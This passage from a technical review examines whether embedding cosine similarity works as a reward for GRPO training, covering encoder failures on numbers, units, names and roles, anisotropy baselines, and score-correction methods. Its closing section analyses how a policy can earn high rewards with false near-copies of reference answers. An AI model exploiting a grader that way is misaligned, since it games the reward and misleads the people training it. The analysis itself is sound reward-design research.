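Encoders built on large language models (LLMs) averaged 56%, against 51% for older and smaller ones. The gap was widest in the easy formats. On percentages, the LLM-based encoders scored between 57% and 70%, while the older ones scored between 51% and 55%. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, a smaller relative of the encoder in OpenAI's cosine grader, scored 52.7% on the original questions and 55.0% on percentages. Extra training on financial text made almost no difference on the original questions, where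 e5-mistral-7b-instruct scored 51.5% and its financial version, Fin-E5, scored 51.7%.

Encoders were less accurate on numbers with more significant figures, which fits the tokenization account. But tokenization can't be the whole explanation, because writing numbers out in words ("twenty-four" for 24) helped most encoders only slightly. Encoders also didn't do consistently better on numbers that appear often in training data, as estimated from the lengths of the token vectors. They were much better at questions about values above a threshold than values below one, and Deng and colleagues don't establish why.

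Deng and colleagues also tried to recover the number from each answer's embedding with a linear regression, and concluded that numbers are easier to read from the older encoders. Their figures don't support this, because every adjusted R² they report is above 1. Adjusted R² measures fit and normally cannot exceed 1. It does so when a regression has more inputs than test examples, and a higher value then means a worse fit.

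The main test is harder than grading because it requires an encoder to compare sizes. The encoder has to place a 20% stake nearer than a 5% stake to a question about 15%. An embedding reward only has to reflect that the policy's number differs from the reference's. If the rest of the text is identical, an answer with the right number always scores at least as high as one with a wrong number, because two identical texts have a cosine of 1. A score of 51.9% on the test therefore doesn't mean that an embedding reward would pick the right number only 52% of the time.

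Another of their experiments is closer to grading. They wrote 1,000 versions of a sentence about a shareholder named John Smith, with his shareholding running from 1 to 1,000, and embedded them with Qwen3-Embedding-8B. Sentences with neighbouring numbers had cosines close to 1, higher than when the same numbers were embedded alone. Neighbouring numbers are the hardest case, and the embeddings might well separate 30 from 90 more clearly. Still, the surrounding words evidently hide much of the difference between numbers. The main test also suggests this, since most encoders improved when the researchers shortened the questions to the form "Which number is above 200?".

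### How wrong is the number?

A reward that gives partial credit should fall steadily as the policy's number moves away from the correct one. Opitz and Michail (2026), in *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways*, tested whether cosine similarity does this for length, mass, volume and time. They embedded bare phrases such as "5 meters" and "8 meters" with 24 encoders and checked whether phrases closer in quantity also had higher cosines. On average, the encoders ordered 68% of comparisons correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. The best, multilingual-e5-large-instruct, reached 75%. Larger and newer encoders were not clearly better.

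Many of the errors reflected how the numbers are written. In both encoders that Opitz and Michail examined closely, 2.5 was more similar to 7.5 than to 3, whatever the unit. If this carries over to full answers, a policy that triples the correct figure could score higher than one that is off by a fifth.

Units cause the opposite problem, in which a correct answer loses credit. An answer that gives the thirty-day deadline as 720 hours is right, but neither encoder reliably gave equal quantities in different units a cosine near 1. The best match was between seconds and milliseconds in Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, at about 0.9. In all-mpnet-base-v2, the similarity between equivalent measurements dropped sharply as the quantities grew. Even "nine liters" and "9 liters" matched poorly in the Qwen encoder. Training a policy on such scores would reward it for copying the reference's unit and number format,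 which is harmless in itself but unrelated to whether the quantity is right.

Reweighting the embedding helps less here than it did with negation in CLIP. Opitz and Michail trained a linear regression to predict the true distance between two quantities from the entry-by-entry differences between their embeddings, so that it could give more weight to whichever entries recorded size. On test data, the average rank correlation with the true distances rose only from 33 to 36 on a scale where 100 is perfect, and no encoder exceeded 52. A more complicated method might extract more, but reweighting alone seems unlikely to be enough for quantities.

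These tests leave out the plainest unit error, the right number with the wrong unit, as in "30 hours" for "30 days".

Dates have received even less attention. Deng and colleagues excluded comparisons of dates because they are more complex. *TEMPS* (2026), a paper on searching documents by time, finds that embedding-based search matches topics well but times poorly. With a separate component for time, its system ranked the right document first for 25% of queries on one benchmark, compared with 20% for the best earlier system. The benchmark measures search, so it doesn't show how the cosine changes when an answer gives the wrong year.

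### Names

In *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference*, Wang, Brahman and colleagues (2026) compared several similarity measures inside a reward and found that counting shared words worked better than embeddings. A language model reads a response and guesses the instruction that produced it, and the reward is the similarity between this guess and the real instruction. If the response is off topic, the guess should be too.

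Each similarity measure was tested as the reward for picking the best of four responses on RewardBench2, a benchmark for reward models. Random choice gets 25%. Averaged over four models that guessed the instructions, accuracy was 37.4% with word-level F1, which combines the share of the guess's words found in the original with the share of the original's words found in the guess. BERTScore, which compares the embeddings of individual tokens, got 36.1%. Cosine similarity between whole-text embeddings from RoBERTa-Large got 27.7%.

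One reason Wang and colleagues suggest is that instructions often depend on a particular name. Their example is New York City and Los Angeles, which they say have high embedding similarity but refer to different places, though they report no measured value. Word F1 does drop when the name changes. Under their counting rules, which ignore articles, "Plan a weekend in New York City" and "Plan a weekend in Los Angeles" have an F1 of only 0.55.

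This result doesn't make word F1 a better way to grade answers. Wang and colleagues compared instructions with each other, and instructions are usually short, so one name makes up much of the text. In a long answer, a single wrong name would barely lower word F1, and the negated Copernicus answer already scored 0.96 on word overlap. The choice of encoder also matters, because RoBERTa-Large was trained to fill in missing words, without the contrastive training that makes cosines between sentences meaningful. An encoder designed for comparing texts might have done much better.

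Narayana, Srivardhani and Konda (2026), in *Domain-Specific Text Embedding Models for Entity Resolution*, tested encoders that do have such training. They invented records of firms and people, and paired each with a reworded record of the same firm or person and a similar record of a different one. For instance, "Horizon Technologies Limited" at Suite 4, 28 King Street, London, had to match "Horizon Technologies Ltd" at Ste 4, 28 King St, and not a firm of the same name in Manchester. The true match's cosine similarity was higher by at least 0.10 in 61% of cases with BGE Base and 64% with all-MiniLM-L6-v2.

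GRPO doesn't need a lead as large as 0.10, because it rescales the scores within each group. Narayana and colleagues say that the encoders generally ranked the true match first, but don't give the rate. Many of their false matches kept the name and changed the address, so the test covers identity more broadly, not just swapped names.

Research on fact-checking offers indirect evidence about swapped names. In *When Claims Evolve*, Magomere, La Malfa and colleagues (2025) edited claims from social media and measured how well search systems still found the relevant fact-check. One edit replaced names, such as changing "a Harvard study" to "an Oxford study". When they replaced every name, BM25, a standard keyword method, lost 12.4 points of average precision. The encoder all-mpnet-base-v2 lost 9.8 points, and SFR-Embedding-Mistral, a much larger encoder, lost only 1.1.

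Magomere and colleagues chose edits that left the fact-check applicable, so a small loss is good for their purpose. A grader needs a large one, since an answer that credits Oxford with Harvard's study is wrong. These figures don't give the cosine between a correct answer and the same answer with another name, because a search system can still find the right document after its cosine has dropped, as long as no other document scores higher.

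### When a metric picks the answer

Machine translation provides an early case of using a neural metric to choose among many candidates. In *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Amrhein and Sennrich (2022) studied COMET, which embeds the source sentence, the translation and a reference, then passes the embeddings to a trained scoring layer instead of taking their cosine. They sampled 100 translations of each sentence, scored each one against the others with COMET, and kept the one with the highest average score.

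The winning translations often had wrong numbers or names, even when most of the candidates had the right ones. One gave 1980 as the year a musician left his band, although the source had 1970. Of the numbers the researchers checked, 7.2% were wrong in translations chosen by one version of COMET and 16.6% in those chosen by another. Two older metrics based on matching words and characters did better, at 4.4% and 4.6%.

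Amrhein and Sennrich then edited correct translations to find out what COMET penalises. Replacing a whole noun with another lowered the score by 0.33 on average. Replacing a name lowered it by 0.11, and replacing a number by only 0.05. Much of the gap may arise because a random noun usually changes the topic of the sentence and a different number doesn't.

In an earlier test by other researchers, however, COMET usually scored a correct human translation above one with swapped numbers. It had trouble when the candidates differed in many ways at once, because a slightly better score for something else could outweigh the small penalty for a wrong number. An embedding reward also has to compare such candidates whenever a policy generates several differently worded answers to one question. Retraining COMET on examples with damaged numbers and names reduced the weakness but did not remove it.

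### Who did what to whom

"Copernicus acquired Kepler" and "Kepler acquired Copernicus" contain the same words, so any metric that counts shared words gives them a perfect score. An embedding can distinguish them better because the encoder processes words in order, but how much better depends on how much information about that order remains after pooling.

Ralev, Baral and colleagues (2026), in *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization*, explain why some of it may get lost. A good search embedding for a sentence has to lie close to the embeddings of the things the sentence mentions. According to earlier theoretical work on which they draw, the best way to arrange this under cosine similarity is roughly to add the parts together:

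e("Copernicus acquired Kepler") ≈ [e("Copernicus") + e("acquired") + e("Kepler")] / length of the sum

A sum is the same in any order, so if the formula held exactly, the two sentences would have a cosine of 1. Real encoders only approximate the formula, but Ralev and colleagues found that after an encoder had ordinary training on questions and answers, sentences with swapped roles or reordered words still had cosines close to those of genuine matches.

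Li and colleagues swapped two participants in some of their test sentences, so that "The snake bites the tiger" became "The tiger bites the snake". Across 29 encoders, the swapped sentence scored at least as high as a true paraphrase in 20.84% of cases. The encoders handled roles better than negation. But random swaps sometimes produce nonsense, such as leaves eating a horse, which may be easier to separate from the original than a swap of the two companies in a takeover, where either could plausibly have bought the other.

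The best-known collection of such errors is PAWS (Paraphrase Adversaries from Word Scrambling). Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019) assembled 108,463 sentence pairs with heavily overlapping words. In some pairs only the word order differs, so a flight from New York to Florida becomes a flight from Florida to New York. Models trained on earlier data to recognise paraphrases got less than 40% of PAWS pairs right, and adding PAWS to the training data raised this to 85%. Those models classified pairs as paraphrases or not, so their accuracy is weak evidence about cosine scores. Li and colleagues took only the true paraphrases from PAWS and made their own false sentences.

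### Detecting hallucinated answers

Some systems use embeddings to detect hallucinations, meaning claims that an answer's source documents don't support. They compute the cosine similarity between the answer and each document, and flag the answer if the highest similarity falls below a threshold. Sinha (2025), in *The Semantic Illusion*, set the threshold to catch about 95% of hallucinated answers and then counted how many faithful answers the detector also flagged.

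On HaluEval, a collection of correct answers and hallucinations written by ChatGPT, a detector based on cosine similarity had to wrongly flag every faithful answer to catch 95% of the hallucinations. This held for a BGE encoder and for text-embedding-3-large, the encoder in OpenAI's cosine grader, although the second result appears to rest on only about 100 faithful answers. The result is only slightly worse than chance, since flagging 95% of answers at random would wrongly flag 95% of the faithful ones, but it means the cosine gave the detector no useful information.

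The same approach performed very well on easier data. When Sinha used answers to other questions as the false answers, a detector that combined embeddings with two other measures caught 96% of them and flagged no faithful answers. Testing only on false answers of this kind would have made the method seem to work.

As a judge on HaluEval, GPT-4o-mini caught 67% of the hallucinations and wrongly flagged 7% of the faithful answers. Sinha estimates that the embedding-based detector, if set to catch only 67% of the hallucinations, would still wrongly flag about 78% of the faithful answers. The texts therefore contained enough information to distinguish many of the hallucinations from faithful answers.

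This evidence is only indirectly relevant to embedding rewards. Sinha compared answers with source documents, which contain much besides the answer. A short reference answer should be easier to compare with. HaluEval also mixes many kinds of error. In a sample of 30 that Sinha read, 87% were subtle rewordings or plausible inferences, such as claims attributed to the wrong person, so wrong numbers or names alone cannot explain the result.

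### Measurements by type of error

The figures in this table come from different tasks, so a cosine in one row can't be compared directly with an accuracy in another.

| Error | Example pair | Measured result | Encoder | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong key fact | "The capital of France is Paris" / "… Madrid" | Mean cosine 0.91 | sentence-t5-large | Hoche and colleagues |
| Number on the wrong side of a threshold | "a 20% stake" / "a 5% stake", for "over 15%" | Right answer closer in 51.9% of cases (chance 50%) | Average of 13 | Deng and colleagues |
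| Number further from the right one | "3 meters" / "7.5 meters", against "2.5 meters" | 68% of comparisons in the right order (chance 50%) | Average of 24 | Opitz and Michail |
| Same quantity in another unit (a correct answer) | "1 second" / "1000 milliseconds" | Cosine up to about 0.9, lower for other units | Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | Opitz and Michail |
| Right number, wrong unit | "30 days" / "30 hours" | No good measurement found | – | – |
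| Wrong date | "in March 2024" / "in March 2025" | No good measurement found | – | – |
| Wrong name, all else equal | "New York City" / "Los Angeles" | No good measurement found | – | – |
| Different firm or person | Horizon Technologies in London / in Manchester | True match ahead by 0.10 or more in 61% and 64% of cases | BGE Base, all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | Narayana and colleagues |
| Reversed roles | "The snake bites the tiger" / "The tiger bites the snake" | False sentence at least level with the paraphrase in 20.84% of cases | 29 encoders | Li and colleagues |
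| Mixed hallucinations, against source documents | Various | All faithful answers flagged when catching 95% of false ones | text-embedding-3-large | Sinha |

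## Why unrelated answers also score high

Contradictory answers, such as "Paris" and "Madrid" as the capital of France, had an average cosine of 0.91 with sentence-t5-large. That score should be compared with the encoder's average for unrelated texts. Ren, Sun and Liang (2025), in *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings*, embedded 100,000 Wikipedia sentences with each of 38 encoders, and their figure for sentence-t5-large implies an average cosine of about 0.66 between two sentences picked at random. The useful part of this encoder's scale therefore starts near 0.66, and the contradictory answers are about three quarters of the way from there to 1.

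### The baseline

Researchers call an encoder anisotropic when its embeddings crowd into a narrow cone. The usual measure is the average cosine between random texts x and x′:

baseline = average of cos(E(x), E(x′))

If embeddings pointed evenly in all directions, the average cosine between two randomly chosen embeddings would be 0. Individual cosines would typically differ from 0 by only about 1/√d, where d is the number of entries in an embedding. For an embedding with 3,072 entries, that is about 0.018.

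The baseline, the average cosine similarity between unrelated texts, is high when all embeddings share a large component. Let μ be the average embedding of a large collection of texts, so that each embedding is μ plus a remainder. In the dot product of two unrelated texts' embeddings, the terms containing remainders average to zero, which leaves μ · μ. For embeddings of length 1, the baseline is thus the squared length of μ, as Liu and Shu (2026) show in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*. Ren and colleagues measured a length of 0.81 for μ in sentence-t5-large, which gives a baseline of 0.81², or 0.66.

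*How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) compared the vectors that three language models give to words in context. In the last layer of GPT-2, two random words had a cosine of almost 1 on average. Ethayarajh concluded that a cosine score can only be interpreted relative to the average for random words. A cosine of 0.95 between two uses of the same word suggests they are nearly identical if random words average 0, but if random words average 0.99, the two uses are less alike than random words are.

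Contrastive training seemed to offer a cure. In 2020, Wang and Isola proved that its loss, in the limit, favours embeddings that spread evenly over all directions while matching texts stay together. Real encoders stop well short of that limit. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, measured the baseline of 19 encoders on sentences from seven datasets. Ten of them show the range:

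| Encoder | Contrastive training | Average cosine of random pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| all-mpnet-base | Yes | 0.016 |
| all-MiniLM-L6 | Yes | 0.018 |
| BGE-large | Yes | 0.308 |
| E5-Mistral-7B | Yes | 0.406 |
| SFR-Embedding-Mistral | Yes | 0.415 |
| E5-large | Yes | 0.696 |
| multilingual-E5-large | Yes | 0.707 |
| BERT-base | No | 0.549 |
| RoBERTa-base | No | 0.954 |
| GPT-2 | No | 0.996 |

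The E5 encoders stand out among those with contrastive training, probably because of their temperature, which Tacheny (2026) gives as 0.01 in *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*. At that temperature, a lead of 0.1 in cosine makes the true partner e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely as a given negative in the contrastive loss, compared with about seven times at a temperature of 0.05. Tiny gaps in cosine are therefore enough to make the loss small at 0.01, so training does little to spread the scores over the rest of the scale.

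Cao's measurements on STS-B show the effect clearly. For pairs that people had rated in the lowest fifth of the similarity scale, most encoders gave cosines between 0.2 and 0.8, but the E5 encoders gave 0.6 to 1.

An encoder with a high baseline can still rank pairs well. Of the six encoders Tacheny tested on STS-B, e5-base agreed best with people about which pairs were more similar, with a rank correlation of 0.864. GPT-2 has a different problem, which is that a single coordinate holds 41% of the variance in its embeddings and dominates the others. In E5-large, no coordinate holds more than 0.2%. Some researchers use "anisotropy" only for this uneven spread, not for a high average cosine. The distinction matters because *Stable Anisotropic Regularization* (2023) found that penalising the average cosine during training moved the mean of the embeddings without making their spread any more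 even.

The baseline also depends on the texts. BGE-base averaged 0.32 on Parupudi's sentences, but Liu and Shu measured 0.48 on answers from the question site Stack Exchange and 0.52 on political comments from Reddit. Text length is one reason. When Liu and Shu cut the same 20,000 comments to ten words, the average BGE-base cosine between them was 0.45, compared with 0.61 at 150 words. An instruction placed before the text can also shift the baseline. Ren and colleagues' figures imply that an instruction to classify the text raised it from 0.72 to 0.86 for multilingual-e5-large-instruct.

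A narrow subject has a similar effect. In *Where A Small Language Model Helps in Invoice Categorisation* (2026), invoices had an average cosine of 0.3 to 0.5 even with a sentence encoder trained for comparison. Training questions about one company's policies would probably produce a high baseline for the same reason, so a published figure can't replace measuring the baseline on the actual answers.

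### Does a raw cosine mean anything?

Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) argued in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* that cosine values can be arbitrary. They studied linear recommender models, which learn one vector per user and one per film and predict a user's interest in a film from the dot product of their vectors.

Suppose two films have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are perpendicular and so have a cosine of 0. If we multiply the first entry of every film vector by 3 and divide the first entry of every user vector by 3, every dot product between a user and a film stays the same, and so do the model's predictions. But the film vectors are now (3, 1) and (3, −1), and their cosine is 0.8.

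Both versions are equally good solutions for one common training objective, so the data don't determine the cosine. In an extreme case, Steck and colleagues found a valid solution in which every pair of different films had a cosine of 0. A second objective, which penalises the size of the user and film vectors separately, does give unique cosines, but they left open whether those are the best measure of similarity. Their proof covers only linear models, though they expected deep models to have similar or worse problems. Their suggested remedies include training directly on cosine similarity.

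Bouhsine (2026) discusses that remedy in a reply, *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*. If training keeps every vector at length 1, as contrastive training normally does, stretching one entry would change the vector's length, which rules out the arbitrary versions. Bouhsine's proof overlooks special cases, such as vectors whose entries all have the same size, but the conclusion holds when the vectors are varied enough. Bouhsine concedes that scaling the vectors to length 1 only after training doesn't help, because the arbitrary stretching has already affected their angles.

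Bouhsine's reply is convincing on the point in dispute, so Steck and colleagues' example is a poor reason to distrust a modern sentence encoder. However, Bouhsine also says that such encoders' scores "reflect genuine semantic relationships", which doesn't follow, because a score can have a unique value without having a fixed meaning.

Unrelated answers can score high because the contrastive loss depends only on the differences between the true partner's cosine and those of the negatives. A partner at 0.8 with negatives at 0.2 gives the same loss as a partner at 0.9 with negatives at 0.3, so the loss doesn't directly set the level of the scores. Tacheny's measurements are consistent with this. On a scale from 0 to 1, humans gave an average rating of about 0.7 to 0.76 to the STS-B pairs with a cosine near 0.8 under three older encoders, but only about 0.2 to those with the same cosine under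 e5-base and gte-base.

The order of the scores is more trustworthy, but only for the kind of similarity that the encoder learned. Across the ten encoders that Parupudi classed as well spread, cosine had an average rank correlation of 0.857 with human ratings on STS-B. On PAWS, whose false paraphrases reuse the words of the original, the correlation was 0.236. Parupudi also tried 18 other standard formulas, but on these encoders even the best improved the rank correlation by only 0.001 on average.

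### What the baseline does to a reward

The damage depends on how the grader uses the score, and is worst with a fixed pass mark. If the pass mark were a cosine of at least 0.8, 17.5% of Tacheny's STS-B pairs would pass with all-mpnet-base-v2, 82.6% with e5-base and 84.5% with gte-base. People had rated fewer than a third of the pairs that passed with e5-base as very similar. In GRPO, a model would often learn nothing from such a reward, because eight answers to one question would usually all be on the right subject and all pass.

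Raising the pass mark doesn't solve the problem of near-copies. Cao gives the example of a headline, "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity", and a paraphrase that people rated 0.96 out of 1, "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity". With e5-base-v2, the paraphrase had a cosine of 0.94 with the headline, while a negated copy of the headline had 0.97. Any pass mark that accepts the paraphrase therefore also accepts the negated copy. Of the nine encoders Cao lists for this example, eight gave the negated copy a higher score than the paraphrase, and one gave them the same score.

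When the grader adds the cosine to other scores, the embedding term behaves almost like a constant. Suppose a separate check gives 1 point for a correct final answer and the policy writes four answers:

| Answer | Cosine | Advantage if A and B pass the check | Advantage if all four pass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.88 | +0.96 | −1.34 |
| B | 0.92 | +1.04 | +0.45 |
| C | 0.94 | −0.96 | +1.34 |
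| D | 0.90 | −1.04 | −0.45 |

In the first case, the check determines nearly all of the update, and the cosine adjusts it only slightly. In the second, the check gives every answer the same score, so the cosine alone determines the update, as it would if all four answers failed. A term that looks negligible in the total can therefore determine much of the training if the other scores often tie.

When the embedding score is the only reward, GRPO's rescaling within each group cancels any constant baseline. If an encoder's scores differ by only a few hundredths, an algorithm that subtracted the group's mean without dividing by the standard deviation would make very weak updates.

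The same rescaling magnifies rounding errors. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in model training, neighbouring values between 0.5 and 1 are about 0.004 apart. A grader that computed cosines in this format would have only about a dozen possible scores between 0.90 and 0.95, so rounding could decide which of two equally good answers the policy learns to prefer. Computing the final cosine in 32-bit precision makes the rounding error from this step negligible.

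### Threshold and rescale

The simplest repair is to discard the unused part of the scale. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax*, did this when they trained a model on Tibetan. With s as the cosine, their reward is

r = 0 if s ≤ τ, and r = (s − τ) / (1 − τ) if s > τ

Here τ is a threshold, not the temperature of the contrastive loss. They set it to the similarity they considered minimally adequate after a short round of ordinary fine-tuning, so that reinforcement learning would focus on improving decent answers instead of responding to differences between poor ones. They then added a score for staying in the right language, weighting similarity at 1.5 and language at 1.

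Rescaling gives the embedding term more influence in such a sum because it multiplies every difference above the threshold by 1/(1 − τ), including differences that favor a false answer. With τ = 0.9, the polar bear paraphrase gets 0.40 and its negated copy gets 0.70, so the false text's lead grows from 0.03 to 0.30. With τ = 0.95, the paraphrase gets 0 and the negated copy still gets 0.40. If the embedding reward is used alone and every answer in a group is above the threshold, GRPO cancels the rescaling.

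Tacheny's repair is to fit a curve that converts each encoder's cosines into human ratings. One version is a sigmoid,

g(s) = 1 / (1 + e^−(as + b))

with a and b fitted to rated sentence pairs. This makes a pass mark much more meaningful. At a calibrated threshold of 0.8, between 79% and 86% of the accepted pairs were very similar according to people, whichever encoder or curve Tacheny used. For e5-base, the raw figure had been 30%. The fitted values were off by more on two datasets that people had rated under different instructions, so a grader would need ratings of its own kind of answer.

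Neither method can rank the paraphrase above the negated copy. If g never decreases, then s(copy) > s(paraphrase) implies g(s(copy)) ≥ g(s(paraphrase)). The curve can change the sizes of the advantages in GRPO, but the negated copy's advantage is never lower than the paraphrase's. At best, the curve produces a tie, for example by giving the maximum reward to everything above 0.9. GRPO would then give the true and false texts the same advantage.

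### Centring and whitening

Centring removes the shared component from the embeddings themselves. The grader subtracts μ from each embedding and computes the cosine of what is left:

s′ = (a − μ) · (b − μ) / (‖a − μ‖ ‖b − μ‖)

What this does to a near-copy can be derived. Write m for the squared length of μ, which is also the baseline, and suppose that both texts are equally typical, meaning that a · μ = b · μ = m. The numerator is then s − m, and each squared length in the denominator is 1 − m, so

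s′ = (s − m) / (1 − m)

This is the threshold-and-rescale formula with the baseline as the threshold. Centring is therefore another increasing transformation for equally typical texts, so it does not change their order.

For e5-base-v2, Ren and colleagues measured a mean vector of length 0.83, so m is 0.69. Centring lowers the paraphrase's score from 0.94 to 0.81 and the negated copy's from 0.97 to 0.90, so the negated copy still scores higher. That order could change only if the texts differed in their cosine with μ. If the headline and its negated copy both have the average cosine of 0.83, the paraphrase would need one below about 0.67 to score higher than the negated copy, and a value that low would be rather unusual for a sentence.

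Centring can also mislead when some texts are more typical than others. Liu and Shu reanalysed an experiment in which stories written with an AI-generated idea were more alike than stories written without one. After centring, the result reversed with all three encoders. The AI-assisted stories were closer to the average, so subtracting μ left short vectors, and scaling these back to length 1 inflated the small differences between them. Centring could likewise distort the score of an answer written in very ordinary language.

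Whitening goes further. It subtracts μ and then divides the embedding's component along each principal direction by the standard deviation of the embeddings in that direction:

e′ = Λ^(−1/2) Uᵀ (e − μ)

The columns of U are the principal directions and Λ contains the variances along them. The grader then scales e′ to length 1 as before. Whitening reweights the directions, so it can change which of two answers scores higher even if they are equally typical.

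In the earlier illustration, negation moved an embedding by 0.31 and rewording moved it by 0.55. Ignoring the final scaling, whitening would have to stretch the negation shift about 1.8 times as much as the rewording shift to make the two equal. It would stretch it at least that much if the variance along the negation direction were less than about a third of the variance along the rewording directions. This is possible, since most sentences in an ordinary collection aren't negated, but whitening also stretches every other low-variance direction, regardless of what it encodes.

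Whitening lowered the average score of all five encoders that Ren and colleagues tested on general benchmarks, by 0.64 to 5.18 percentage points. Removing only the direction of μ was much safer, changing scores by −0.05 to +0.69 points. Parupudi likewise found that removing the ten strongest directions slightly worsened cosine's ranking on well-spread encoders, apparently because those directions carry useful information. These benchmarks don't test near-copies, so whitening might help a grader while making the encoder worse at other tasks, but there is no evidence for that yet.

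### Subtracting similarity to an average text

Pappone, Lazzaroni and colleagues (2025), in *Shaping Explanations*, used a different correction when they trained a model to explain answers to Italian medical school entrance questions. They found that explanations generally had high cosines with each other, so they subtracted each explanation's similarity to an average one:

r(y) = 4 [cos(E(y), E(y*)) − cos(E(y), v)]

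Here v is the average embedding of random texts from the dataset. The factor of 4 stretches the result to roughly 0 to 1, so that it counts about as much as each of the three other scores in the sum, which are worth up to 1 point each.

Unlike a fixed baseline, the subtracted term depends on the policy's answer, so the formula penalises generic answers. Subtracting the reference answer's similarity to v instead would lower every reward in a group by the same amount, which would have no effect under GRPO. Suppose a vague answer and a specific one both have a cosine of 0.90 with the reference, but their cosines with the average text are 0.86 and 0.80. The vague answer gets 0.16 and the specific one 0.40, whereas plain cosine similarity would reward them equally.

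For a near-copy, the effect again has to be derived, since it has not been measured. Let s be an answer's cosine with the reference and t its cosine with the average text. The near-copy's lead over the paraphrase is

4 [(s_copy − s_paraphrase) − (t_copy − t_paraphrase)]

If both texts are equally close to the average, the second bracket is zero and the near-copy keeps its lead. The polar bear example shows how little the repairs do in that case:

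| Reward for e5-base-v2 | Paraphrase | Negated copy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain cosine | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Threshold and rescale, τ = 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Centring | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Subtracting similarity to an average text | 0.44 | 0.56 |

The cosines in the top row are from Cao. The last two rows are calculated by assuming that every text's cosine with the mean embedding is 0.83, the encoder's average.

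The subtraction reverses the order only if the negated copy is closer to the average text than the paraphrase is, by more than 0.03. This will sometimes happen, since the difference needed is smaller than with centring. But the difference doesn't depend on which text is true, and the paraphrase can just as easily be the closer one. If the reference uses a company's peculiar legal phrasing, a near-copy keeps that phrasing and stays far from the average, while a correct answer in plain words is closer to it. The subtraction would then increase the false answer's lead.

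## How a policy can earn high scores with wrong answers

An embedding reward can lead a policy towards wrong answers in two ways. Sometimes a false answer that reuses the reference's wording outscores a true answer worded differently, so the updates favour the false answer. In other cases, right and wrong answers score about the same, and training improves topic and style while accuracy drifts.

The same ratio describes both cases. For one group of answers, let D be the average reward of the correct answers minus the average reward of the wrong ones, and let S be the standard deviation of all the rewards in the group. After GRPO's rescaling, the average advantage of the correct answers exceeds that of the wrong ones by

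D / S

If this number is negative, training pushes the policy towards errors. If it is close to zero, other factors that affect the score determine what the policy learns.

### When the false answer scores higher

Suppose the policy writes four answers to the Copernicus question. Two are correct paraphrases with a cosine of 0.89, and two are negated near-copies with a cosine of 0.94, the values that Cao measured with bge-large-en-v1.5 for the polar bear headline. The mean is 0.915 and the standard deviation is 0.025, so the advantages are

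- paraphrases: (0.89 − 0.915) / 0.025 = −1
- near-copies: (0.94 − 0.915) / 0.025 = +1

A gap of 0.05 in favour of the false answers produces exactly the same advantages as a grader that gives 1 to every false answer and 0 to every true one, so it pushes the policy towards the false answers just as strongly.

A near-copy gets an even larger advantage when it is the only one in its group. In a group of eight, with seven paraphrases at 0.89 and one near-copy at 0.94, the near-copy's advantage is about +2.65 and each paraphrase's is about −0.38. A group with one complete success and seven failures would have the same advantages, and *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) proves that this holds however small the gap between the two scores is.

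Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out where such updates lead. They studied GRPO with a faulty pass/fail grader, and found that the advantage gap between right and wrong answers has the same form as above:

J / σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, and J is the rate at which the grader passes correct answers minus the rate at which it passes wrong ones. In their model, wrong answers die out if J is positive, however small, and take over if J is negative. They tested this by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to write Python code with deliberately corrupted graders. Accuracy on held-out problems rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative.

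The experiment used pass/fail rewards, but the underlying equation depends only on the difference in average advantage between two kinds of answer, so D can replace J. A policy whose groups keep producing a negative D should therefore get steadily worse.

D will not be negative on every question, since in Cao's tests the negation outscored a nearly equivalent sentence only about 23% of the time. Further training may also correct the problem. If the policy has learned to write in the style of the references, its true answers will use their wording too, and a true answer might score 0.99 while the false near-copy stays at 0.94. In a group with two of each, the advantages are +1 for the true answers and −1 for the false ones, so the updates undo the earlier damage.

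This recovery is a deduction, and it works only if the policy sometimes writes the true answer in the right wording. Rad and colleagues point out that GRPO can strengthen only answers the policy already samples. If the policy always gives the deadline as 90 days, learning the references' style will only make it say 90 days in that style.

### When right and wrong answers score alike

Suppose correctness adds only 0.01 to the reward on average, and rewards within a group have a standard deviation of 0.04. D/S is then 0.01/0.04 = 0.25. With a perfect pass/fail grader and half the answers correct, D/S would be 1/0.5 = 2, so the similarity reward pushes the policy towards correct answers an eighth as strongly.

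The push towards everything else is as strong as ever, because GRPO always rescales the rewards to the same overall spread. If half the answers are correct, correctness accounts for less than 2% of the variance in the advantages:

½ × ½ × 0.25² ≈ 0.016

The remaining 98% comes from other differences between the answers. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen correct answer would outscore a randomly chosen wrong one about 57% of the time.

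In Rad and colleagues' model, even this small edge would eventually be enough, since noise slows learning without changing its direction. A small edge is probably less reliable with an embedding reward, because the other 98% consistently favours the same wording, length and tone, so its effects accumulate over many questions instead of averaging out like random noise. The edge of 0.01 may also disappear during training. If correct answers score higher mainly because they tend to stay on the subject, they lose that advantage once the policy learns to keep every answer on the subject.

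If right and wrong answers score exactly the same, the result depends on which the policy already writes more often. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) examines what GRPO does with several equally good answers. Each one gets the same positive advantage A⁺ when it appears, but the more common answers appear more often, so the expected change in an answer's log-probability is

Δ log π(y) ∝ A⁺ K π(y)

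where K is the number of answers sampled and π(y) is the probability of answer y. In a small simulation with three correct tokens, GRPO ended up producing only one of them. This happened even when all three started out equally likely, because chance differences in sampling broke the tie.

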